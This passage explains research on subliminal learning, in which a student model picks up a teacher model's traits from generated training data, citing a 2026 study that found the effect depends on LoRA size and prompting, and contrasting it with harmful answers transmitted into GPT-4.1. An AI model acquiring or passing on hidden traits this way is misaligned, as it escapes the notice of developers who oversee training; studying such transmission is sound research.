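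Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. Animal preferences passed from teacher to student only when this addition was neither too small nor too large, and they did not pass when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 12.9 percent when it used none, compared with 8.9 percent before training.

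These experiments mainly used two small open models and harmless preferences, so they do not show that full fine-tuning would have prevented the harmful answers from GPT-4.1. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the two sets of results hard to reconcile. The question matters in practice because developers do train models on text from other models with the same starting weights. DeepSeek, for example, trained the original base model on solutions written by an intermediate version of R1.
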